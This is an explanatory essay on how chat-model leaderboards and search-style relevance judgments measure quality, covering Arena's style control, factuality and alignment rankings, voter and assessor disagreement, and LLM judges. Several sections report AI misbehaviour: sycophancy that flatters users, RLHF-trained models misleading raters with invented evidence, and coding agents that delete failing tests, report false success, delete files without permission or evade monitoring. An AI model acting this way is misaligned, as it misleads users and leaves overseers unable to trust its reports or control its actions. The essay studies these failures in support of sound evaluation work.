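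The unadjusted score therefore better predicts which model people will like, while the adjusted score is more useful to readers who suspect that formatting has swayed the voters. It makes sense to publish both, though neither measures whether an answer is true.

Subtracting the average effect of a feature such as length also leaves an advantage for a model that uses the feature only where it wins votes. Suppose a longer answer adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning on how-to prompts and nothing on other prompts, and half of all prompts are how-to prompts. The regression will estimate an effect of roughly 0.4. If a model writes at length only on how-to prompts, it gains 0.8 there and the adjustment subtracts 0.4, which leaves an advantage worth about 70 points on those prompts. Training on votes will tend to produce this behavior even if nobody intends it, because longer answers win more votes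 only on those prompts.

Models can also please people in ways that the regression doesn't measure. In April 2025, Arena said that tone as well as style had been an important factor for the specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick, and joked about needing "emoji control". Its researchers later tried a version that adjusts for emoji and positive sentiment. An evaluator can keep adding such terms, but each one adjusts for a trait that somebody has already noticed.

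Style adjustments made for one kind of task may not suit another. On August 26, 2025, Arena stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default and returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It had noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study them first. Its changelog up to late October 2026 records no return to style control for search.

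Arena did not explain what the differences were, but links are probably among them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that voters preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. For PageRank, a link from an independent site was good evidence of a page's quality because the page's author couldn't add it. In a chat answer, the model chooses the links itself, so they can make the answer look well supported when it isn't.

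### Agreement that pleases the user

Sycophancy is agreement that pleases the user instead of informing them. It is harder to adjust for than length, because the same words can be sycophantic in one conversation and correct in another. A regression with a term for "agrees with the user" would penalise a model for agreeing with users who are right.

The best-known case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

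The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The ratings are a plausible cause of the flattery, but the episode doesn't prove it because several things changed at once.

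OpenAI's tests had failed to stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. Counting sessions per user, as Bing does, would probably not have helped, since flattery may well bring people back more often.

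Experiments give cleaner evidence that people reward this behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic answers made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so they would presumably have voted for the sycophantic answers in a battle.

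In 2026, Arena described a less obvious form of approval-seeking, which it calls "bluster", in its Agent Mode sessions. Agents sometimes push back against a user, but they usually only sound firm and give way when the user presses further. A vote taken after the first reply would miss this, because that reply looks independent.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built a benchmark around this kind of pressure. Its 904 scenarios, which human raters judged realistic, cover 37 behaviours, including sycophancy. Some scenarios give the model conflicting instructions or simulated tools, and others build pressure over several turns. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model resists pressure, not only whether it says it would.

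Evaluators can also look for sycophancy by changing what the user claims to believe. For example, they can ask how long cooked rice keeps, then ask again with "I'm sure it's a week" added, and a third time with "I'm sure it's two days" instead. The right answer is the same in all three versions, so any change in the number is a response to the user's opinion. An ordinary battle doesn't allow this check, because the visitor writes one prompt and then judges how well the answers suit it.

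### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

Training on approval could also make a model's mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preferences. The researchers gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct on programming problems and questions about long passages, then compared their decisions with known answers.

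After preference training, the models persuaded people more often but did not get more tasks right. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 points on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people check for.

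If half of a model's answers are wrong and the share of those that raters accept rises by 24 percentage points, the overall approval rate rises by 12 points. A leaderboard based on approval would show that as progress, even though the model answered no more questions correctly.

Researchers who later reviewed the code behind this result argued in a LessWrong post that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. It is still reasonable to expect a model rewarded for persuading people to learn to persuade them. But the size of the effect under ordinary training is unknown, and the figures of 24 and 18 points don't measure it.

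### Arena's factuality ranking

If voters can't reliably catch errors, an evaluator can check the claims separately. On July 14, 2026, Arena added a ranking based on both preference and factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*. Visitors can switch it on for text and search, but it is off by default.

Arena takes a random sample of battles and breaks each answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be true or false on their own. It keeps claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." Language models then search for evidence online and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

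The study behind the launch covered more than 2 million claims.

| | Text | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battles checked | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims | More than 1.3 million | More than 700,000 |
| Battles with a claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

Search answers had the slightly higher share of true claims but made almost twice as many. The figures imply about one false claim per search answer, against roughly two for every three text answers. (The comparison isn't like for like, since Arena sends prompts that seem to need the web to the search side.)

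#### Combining claims with votes

To turn the claims into a result for a battle, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer and compares the averages. In symbols, with p for an answer's average and T for a fixed constant:

log-odds of the factual result = (p of A − p of B) / T

Arena chose T so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. Suppose T is 0.2, and one answer averages 0.90 and the other 0.60. Dividing the difference of 0.30 by T gives log-odds of 1.5, so the more accurate answer gets 0.82 of a win.

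An answer without checkable claims never loses on factuality. It ties if its opponent's claims are true on the whole and wins if they are false on the whole. If neither answer contains a checkable claim, Arena leaves the battle out of the factual part but still counts the vote.

The composite Bradley-Terry model then fits one strength per model to both kinds of result. Its loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the data, is in essence:

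loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factual results

Arena adds a small penalty that keeps the strengths from growing too large. The default for w, the factuality weight, is 25%. With only two models, and with each loss an average over its own battles, the solution is simple:

fitted win rate = 0.75 × share of votes + 0.25 × average factual result

A model that wins 60% of the votes but averages only 0.40 on factuality gets a fitted win rate of 55%, which cuts its lead from 70 points to 35. It would lose the lead only if its average factuality score fell to 0.20.

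Arena says that the 25% weight makes it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to reach the top. This is true when rivals are close, since a factual average of 0.47 against the runner-up would erase November's 7-point lead at the top of the text board. But a model that voters liked much more than its rivals could still rank first with poor accuracy.

#### Preference and accuracy

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference scores and factuality scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the factuality weight rose. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell heavily. Arena said that people generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest ones were generally more factual.

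The trend over time is more worrying, because developers can evidently get better at winning votes for a year or more without getting more accurate. Preference scores had climbed for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI had also improved steadily on factuality. SpaceXAI's recent releases had become more factual too, but Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, and no version of Claude Opus had beaten 4.5, from November 2025, on factuality until 4.8 came out.

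That doesn't prove that training on votes lowers accuracy. Newer models may attempt harder questions or give more detail, both of which create more chances for error. Random errors in the factuality scores would also weaken the correlation. Search systems evaluated on a test collection all rank the same documents, but chat models can make different claims in response to the same question, so a model that includes only familiar facts can look more accurate than one that attempts the difficult part. Arena gives the extreme example of a refusal, which contains no factual errors but doesn't help the user.

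#### Weaknesses of the score and its checkers

Averaging gives models an incentive to pad their answers. Suppose the checker gives the claim that rice keeps for six days a 5% chance of being true, and a rival's claim of three days a 90% chance. If neither answer contains anything else, the rival gets 0.99 of a win, again with T at 0.2. If the first answer adds four safe statements about containers, each with a 95% chance of being true, its average rises to 0.77 and the rival gets only 0.66 of a win. The first answer still contains the dangerous claim, but the score gives it no more weight than each statement about containers.

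The checkers can also be wrong. If a checker misjudged a random 5% of claims and nobody corrected for it, 87% of claims would be rated true when the real figure was 91%. Arena's calibration is meant to remove this kind of error, and it does so on average if the claims used for calibration resemble the rest. It can still leave errors that affect some subjects more than others. For example, answers on legal and government topics had the lowest factuality in the study, and part of the reason could be that the rules differ from place to place and web pages about them go out of date.

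Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, and they can certainly spend longer checking than a visitor choosing between two answers would. But a search agent relies on web pages, including those that spammers wrote, so search engines' old defences against spam matter here too. If developers train against similar checkers, they will reward claims that a search agent can easily confirm, which is close to, but not the same as, rewarding true claims.

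### Conduct that users may not notice

When a model works as an agent, the falsehoods that matter most may be those about its own work. Arena's Alignment Index, launched on October 8, 2026, measures these falsehoods (deceptive completion), along with unauthorised actions and false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source). Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first published list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

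A clear advantage of using real sessions is that visitors' own tasks are harder for a model to recognise as tests than scenarios made up by researchers. When announcing its latest funding, Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, suggests how common such failures are. Of the 8,600 real coding sessions examined, about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning but told the user, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted, so a user who read only the summary would have had good reason to approve the work.

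Failures this rare make models difficult to rank. The index's 90,000 sessions cover 27 models, an average of about 3,300 each. If a model fails in 2% of its sessions, the 95% error bars are about half a percentage point either way, so the index can't distinguish it from a model that fails in 2.5%. Neighbouring ranks may therefore mean little, even if the gap between the top and bottom models is real.

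An automated checker's false alarms also matter more when failures are rare, and nobody can read that many sessions by hand. Suppose 2% of sessions contain a deceptive completion, and a checker catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of honest sessions. Then 38% of the sessions it flags are honest. If the checker misreads one model's way of reporting more often than another's, that could easily change which model ranks higher.

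The agent's writing also affects the count. An agent that lists every check it ran gives the checker many more statements to compare with the session record than one that only writes "Done". The count of unauthorised actions depends less on what the agent writes, but someone has to decide what the user authorised. A request to "clean up this folder" may or may not include permission to delete the old drafts in it.

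Arena's newest ranking shows why actions are worth recording. Published on December 3, 2026, it measures how often 15 open-weight models carry out dangerous requests, according to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Arena picked 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model got every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models graded its actions.

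The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Arena calls the ranking a preview, and it doesn't yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. When a model began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking an action. A voter who saw only the final messages would have counted those late refusals as good behaviour.

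## Disagreement among assessors and among voters

Flattery and confident errors can sway most voters in the same direction. But voters also disagree, as do the assessors who label documents for search engines. Search researchers have studied disagreement among assessors since the 1950s and found that changing the assessor changes the labels a great deal but the ranking of systems very little. The reasons the rankings stay stable apply only partly to votes on chat answers.

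### Different labels, similar rankings

The first recorded test of a retrieval system failed because the assessors disagreed about which documents were relevant. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) reports that two competing groups indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results separately. Even after each group reconsidered its judgments in light of the other's, they agreed only 30.9% of the time. Later tests avoided such disputes by using one assessor per question.

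A different assessor might have ranked a different system first. Voorhees (1998) tested this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, and returned to it in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). In TREC-4, the person who wrote each topic had already judged the pool. For each topic, two more assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents that person had marked relevant and a sample of up to 200 of the others. According to NIST, fourteen assessors took part.

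Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both assessors marked relevant divided by the number at least one of them marked relevant. If two assessors each mark 100 documents and 60 are on both lists, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The topic's author had an overlap of 0.42 with one of the two other assessors and 0.49 with the other.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that even these low figures are too high for the pool as a whole. The new assessors saw 91% of the documents that the author had marked relevant but only 14% of the rest, so they had little chance to mark any others relevant. For the whole pool, the estimated overlaps are 0.30 and 0.35. The assessors would still give the same label to about nine documents in ten, but mainly because most documents in a pool are irrelevant and both assessors would reject them.

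Voorhees then ranked the systems with different sets of judgments and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. With three sets of labels for each of 48 topics, there are 3^48 ways to pick one assessor per topic, so Voorhees took a random sample of them. The average tau was 0.938, so about 3% of pairs changed order. For the 33 systems that searched the full TREC-4 collection, that is about 16 of 528 pairs.

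NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* reports similar results for other queries, measures and types of assessor, and for group judgments in place of individual ones. On TREC-6, the second set of labels came from a University of Waterloo team that had judged documents while preparing its own entry. The overlap was only 0.33, yet tau ranged from about 0.89 to 0.95 across the two collections. Cleverdon found similar results in 1970, when three aerodynamics experts judged documents again for 42 of the Cranfield questions. The resulting rankings of 19 indexing languages correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the original.

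### Why the rankings held

Averaging over topics is part of the explanation. Suppose that changing the assessor typically shifts the gap between two systems by 0.10 on any one topic, in a random direction. Over 50 topics, the average gap then shifts by about 0.10/√50, or 0.014. A shift of that size won't reverse a lead of 0.05, but it may reverse a lead of 0.01.

Disagreements also tend to affect all systems alike. Suppose one system has eight relevant documents in its top ten and another has five. If a stricter assessor rejects half of them, the first system is left with about four and the second with two or three. Both scores are much lower, but the order is the same. This depends on the assessor rejecting documents from both systems at about the same rate.

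### Expertise, error and overused labels

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of judge. Gold judges were experts in the task who had written the topics, silver judges were experts who hadn't written the topics, and bronze judges were not experts and hadn't written the topics. Agreement between the groups was low, and the choice of group made small but consistent differences to scores and rankings. The researchers concluded that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for experts.

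Saracevic's review suggests that people with less expertise agree less with each other and accept more documents as relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that Carterette and Soboroff (2010) simulated "conservative" assessors, who accept too few documents, and "liberal" ones, who accept too many. Rankings stayed stable only with the conservative assessors.

The difference makes sense because irrelevant documents far outnumber relevant ones. Suppose a pool of 1,500 documents contains 100 relevant ones. A conservative assessor who misses 30 of them still leaves 70 correct labels for scoring. A liberal assessor who wrongly accepts a tenth of the 1,400 irrelevant documents adds 140 false labels, which is more than the number of relevant documents. A system can then earn much of its score by returning the kind of irrelevant document this assessor accepts.

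Some disagreement arises because individual assessors are inconsistent. In a 1964 experiment that Saracevic describes, 46 technical professionals judged the same 34 reports and patent disclosures twice, a month apart. Those who read the full documents agreed with their own earlier judgments only 54% of the time. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) looked at duplicate documents, which should get the same label, and found a high level of inconsistency across many test collections.

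But some inconsistency is systematic. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues found in *The Crowd is Made of People* (2022) that crowd workers' labels vary with the time of day, fatigue and what they have recently seen. If most of the workers are tired, collecting more labels from them won't average out the effect.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 TREC collection with 43 topics. The queries came from Bing's logs without any description of what the user wanted. One query was "dog day afternoon meaning", which could be about the phrase or the film. Two new assessors, from a group of eight retrieval researchers, judged each topic. Overlap was only 0.15 on the four-grade scale, but tau was 0.897.

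That average hid large changes in position by several rankers that used large language models or had learned from them, and many of these fell. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of work on the same collection have fitted some rankers to the original assessors' opinions, though they attribute part of the movement to rankers' sensitivity to the order in which they receive documents. They also treated the new assessors' combined judgments as a ranking and scored it against the original labels, which gave an NDCG of 0.81. The best systems already score 0.78 to 0.80, so a system that scores much higher may only be better at matching one assessor's reading of the queries.

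If a system has been fitted to one group's opinions, changing the judges lowers its score more than its rivals' scores, so disagreement among judges no longer cancels out when systems are compared. Chat developers deliberately fit their models to people's opinions.

### How often voters agree

An Arena visitor resembles Bailey and colleagues' gold judges because the visitor wrote the prompt and knows what it meant. Unlike a gold judge, though, the visitor often isn't an expert, and may have asked for that reason. Someone else judging the same two answers has to guess what the prompt meant. TREC traditionally reduces this guesswork by writing out each topic. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a title, a description of what the user has in mind and a narrative that sets out what counts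 as relevant. Chat prompts rarely come with anything like this.

In their 2024 paper on Arena, Chiang and colleagues compared visitors' votes with experts' judgments. The experts judged battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models without seeing the models' names, and used search engines to check facts. They agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer. They thought the additional disagreement between visitors and experts came mostly from visitors' mistakes, such as overlooking a factual error.

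*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were left out and 63% when they were included. These rates can't be compared directly with Voorhees's overlaps, because two voters who choose between A and B at random will agree half the time.

These figures come from older models that often differed widely in quality, so voters probably agree less when comparing today's leading models. Arena's ordinary votes can't provide a newer figure because each battle gets only one vote. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that voters were right, since they could all believe the same persuasive error.

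If voters' disagreements were only random, they would do little harm. Suppose 20% of votes are coin tosses. A model that would otherwise win 60% of its battles now wins 58%, and one that would win 55% now wins 54%. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same, and with enough votes an evaluator can still detect that order unless the models are nearly tied.

### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Its method estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later extended this method.

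Removing two votes (0.003%) from a sample of 57,477 Arena votes moved first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of GPT-4 Turbo. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

Such upsets affect a Bradley-Terry score more than other votes do because each vote moves the score in proportion to how unexpected it is. A model that loses to an equal falls half a win short of expectation, while one that loses when it had a 95% chance of winning falls 0.95 short. Suppose the model took part in 5,000 battles and the average value of p(1 − p) was 0.2, where p is its chance of winning. Removing two upsets would then raise its strength by about (2 × 0.95)/(5,000 × 0.2), or 0.0019. That is a third of a point on Arena's scale, whereas the standard error of the score would be more than 5 points. Two votes could therefore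 change the order of the two models only because they were practically tied.

The same test gives very different results elsewhere:

| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, vision | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

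Basketball results don't depend on anyone's taste, so a fragile first place isn't evidence of careless voting. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also compares only six models, and they find that the gap between two models' scores affects how easily their order changes, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

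The counts are also upper limits, because the approximate search might miss a smaller set. On the same text sample, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove five votes.

Confidence intervals show how much the scores would vary if similar voters cast new votes. To calculate them, an evaluator can repeatedly draw a random sample from the recorded votes, allowing repeats, and refit the scores each time. If the top two intervals overlap heavily, the evaluator shouldn't claim to know which model is better, and the two-vote result adds little to that warning. But even with ranks that allowed for this uncertainty, Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where removing a few votes made the only first-place model share its position. Any rule that turns overlapping intervals into whole-number ranks will have borderline cases like this.

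### When disagreement does not cancel

A confidence interval assumes that new votes would come from the same mix of people. Suppose one group of voters likes short answers and chooses model A over model B 80% of the time. Everyone else likes detail and chooses A 30% of the time. If the first group casts a share s of the votes, A's overall share is

0.8 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5 × s

A's share of the votes passes 50% when the first group makes up more than 40% of voters. If that group makes up 35%, B leads by 17 points on Arena's scale, and if it makes up 45%, A leads by 17 points. With 10,000 votes, the 95% interval for A's share is only about one percentage point either way, so the evaluator would announce a clear winner in both cases. More votes would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show whether 35% or 45% was the right mix.

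In search, a strict assessor can reject the same page whichever engine returned it. In chat, each model writes its own answers and has its own habits, so a voter who dislikes long answers will tend to mark down the same models across prompts.

A leaderboard with one vote per battle can't reveal whether such groups exist. In each of these three cases, A wins 60% of the votes:

| Why A wins 60% | Two voters agree on the same pair of answers | One voter picks the same model on two prompts |
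| --- | --- | --- |
| Every choice is random, with a 60% chance of A | 52% | 52% |
| A's answer is better on 60% of prompts, and everyone can tell | 100% | 52% |
| 60% of voters always prefer A, and the rest always prefer B | 52% | 100% |

Disagreement among voters may be only noise. It may also arise because the best model depends on the task, in which case users would do best to choose a model for each task, or because it depends on the user, in which case each user should choose the model that suits them. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs several people to judge the same answers and the same people to judge several prompts.

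In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied data with several judgments per comparison and sorted the reasons for disagreement into four broad classes: unclear tasks, style, refusals and annotators' errors. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear tasks or differences in taste, not from error. If someone asks for a poem about autumn without saying what kind, one reader may prefer rhyme and another free verse. Taking the majority's choice as the correct label would treat the other reader's taste as a mistake.

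### What a pooled score measures

When a Bradley-Terry fit pools voters with different tastes, the result resembles the Borda count, an old voting rule in which each voter ranks all the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. The option with the most points wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the connection in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which deals with training reward models on votes that depend on unrecorded factors, such as the voter's group.

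If every pair of models on a leaderboard is compared equally often, ranking them by Bradley-Terry strength gives the Borda order, which is the order of total wins. This is because the best Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and stronger models always have more predicted wins.

The Borda winner can lose to another model in a direct majority vote. If 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though 60% of voters prefer A to B.

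| Model | Votes won against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, although most voters prefer A to either of the others. This ranking may be reasonable, because B is everyone's first or second choice and A comes last for 40% of voters. But readers of a leaderboard may assume that most people prefer the first-place model to the rest, which is false here.

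The result also depends on which other models take part. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and comes first. Huang and colleagues mention a way to exploit this in leaderboards that use mean win rate, a variant of the Borda count. Perlitz and colleagues showed that entering many models slightly weaker than a chosen one raises the chosen model's rank.

### Voters who become harder to please

Voters can also come to disagree with their own past judgments. To measure this on Arena, Chen and colleagues used only models that the developer had published as a fixed, dated version or with public weights. This gave them 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs from May 2023 to August 2024. They treat a vote of "both are bad" as a sign that the better answer fell below the voter's threshold, then estimate how the share of such votes changed over time:

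share of "both are bad" = the pair's own average level + β × months

Each pair has its own level, so β isn't affected by weak pairs being more common in some months than in others. The average share was 17.1%. The table gives β for all the pairs and for narrower comparisons.

| Comparison | Rise per month, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| All fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
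| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First vote of each new voter, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder prompts therefore explain little of the rise. A change in who votes doesn't explain all of it either, because individual voters became harsher. New voters also started out harsher than earlier ones, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so the change seems to be gradual.

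The study identifies voters by IP address, so one "voter" may be several people on a shared network. The records also lack the text of prompts and answers, and they can't show whether voters wanted better answers or had become quicker to spot flaws.

By August 2024, the average model on the site would have won about 78% of battles against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles, compared with 19.4% at the start, so anyone tracking progress by that share would have concluded that the models had hardly improved.

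When voters did pick a winner, their choices were steadier. In the months after May 2023, the stronger model's share of those votes fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, but this drop is based on few votes. The share showed no trend in 2024.

But rising standards can still affect the size of the gaps if "both are bad" counts as a tie, as it does in the ratings that Chen and colleagues fitted. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 64% of all votes pick a winner and the rest are ties, its lead is about 75 points. If that share falls to 50%, roughly as it did during 2024, the lead shrinks to 58 points, even though neither the models nor the preference between them has changed.

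Chen and colleagues offer a way to correct absolute grades for drift. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An evaluator who keeps some unchanged models in circulation can therefore measure changes in voters' standards and correct for them.

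### Choosing whose votes to average

Collecting several judgments on the same item, as search evaluations do, also works well for chat models, but the evaluator needs to do it only for a sample of prompts. With 5,000 votes, one vote on each of 5,000 prompts gives a more precise overall win rate than five votes on each of 1,000 prompts, because votes on the same prompt partly repeat the same information. A few hundred repeated prompts could still show whether close results come from noise, unclear requests or lasting differences in taste. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking every voter both to choose an answer and to say whether the answers are acceptable, which would separate voters' preferences from their standards.

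Voorhees's stability test also works for chat models if the evaluator varies the voters and not just the votes. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on fixed pairs. Resampling individual votes treats each one as an independent opinion, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow. A better test would resample voters, keeping each voter's votes together, and then recalculate the ranking with different mixes of languages, occupations or other groups. The evaluator should report a tie if two models swap places within a plausible range of mixes, or if the confidence intervals don't separate them.

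When a question has a correct answer, an expert's check is better evidence than a majority vote, however large. Separate rankings are more useful than a compromise when people's needs differ persistently. For example, a hospital choosing a model to explain prescriptions to patients with limited English should ask such patients which explanations they understand and have pharmacists check the doses.

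## Language models as assessors

Much of the appeal of model judges is that panels of patients and pharmacists, like teams of assessors, are slow and expensive to assemble. Search researchers have argued since 2023 about whether these judges can replace assessors. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel documents from a 2021 TREC track. The resulting ranking of systems agreed well with the assessors' ranking (a Kendall's tau of 0.86, or 93% of pairs in the same order). Faggioli and colleagues still advised against dropping the assessors, chiefly because a language model is not a person and nobody had shown that its judgments reflect what people find useful.

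### Bing's case for model labels

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) argue for model judges in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, drawing on experience at Bing. People who label documents for someone else's search often misread what the searcher wanted, and more labels from them won't fix that. Bing therefore asked searchers to rate results for their own searches, which gave it about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. The team chose the model and prompt whose labels best matched these preferences, then used them to label results at scale.

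| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 labeled search results slightly more accurately than Microsoft's own staff, at 1/160 of the cost. When Bing retrained parts of its ranker on the model's labels, relevance improved in one step about as much as it normally did in six months.

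The team also tested the model on 3,000 documents from a public TREC collection that assessors had labelled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across 32 prompts, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. For comparison, two groups of trained assessors in an older study had reached 0.52. Asking the model to rate topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to simulate five assessors lowered kappa by 0.13.

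More worryingly, 42 rewordings of the best prompt gave values from 0.50 to 0.72, and nothing in the wording explained which would do well, so an evaluator needs human labels to find out whether a prompt works. Bing also asks trained assessors to relabel a sample of the model's work every week. When there is a large shift in how often they disagree with the model, the assessors are right about as often as the model is. Bing has replaced much of its crowd labelling, but it still depends on people to set and check the standard.

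### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of Bing's method that uses GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77 runs from 19 teams at TREC 2024. The organisers took 301 queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen relevance judgments for them in training. UMBRELA graded the pooled passages for all 301 queries. Human assessors graded passages for some of the queries in one of three ways: without UMBRELA's help, after UMBRELA had removed the passages it rated irrelevant, or by editing UMBRELA's grades.

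The table shows how well UMBRELA's ranking of the runs agreed with the ranking from each set of human judgments, when runs were scored by NDCG on the top 20 passages.

| How assessors worked | Topics | Tau for the overall ranking | Average tau per topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| On filtered pools | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Editing UMBRELA's grades | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

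Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace assessors for comparing runs, and that mixing human and model work brings no obvious benefit. The first conclusion has reasonable support, since UMBRELA and the independent assessors put about 94% of pairs of runs in the same order. The second has less, because the three ways of working covered different topics, and differences between topics could easily hide a benefit.

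On a single topic, UMBRELA and the independent assessors disagreed on 22% of pairs. Averaging over topics removes much of this disagreement, as it did when Voorhees swapped one assessor for another. But each topic had only one human assessor, so we can't tell whether UMBRELA disagreed with that assessor more than another person would have.

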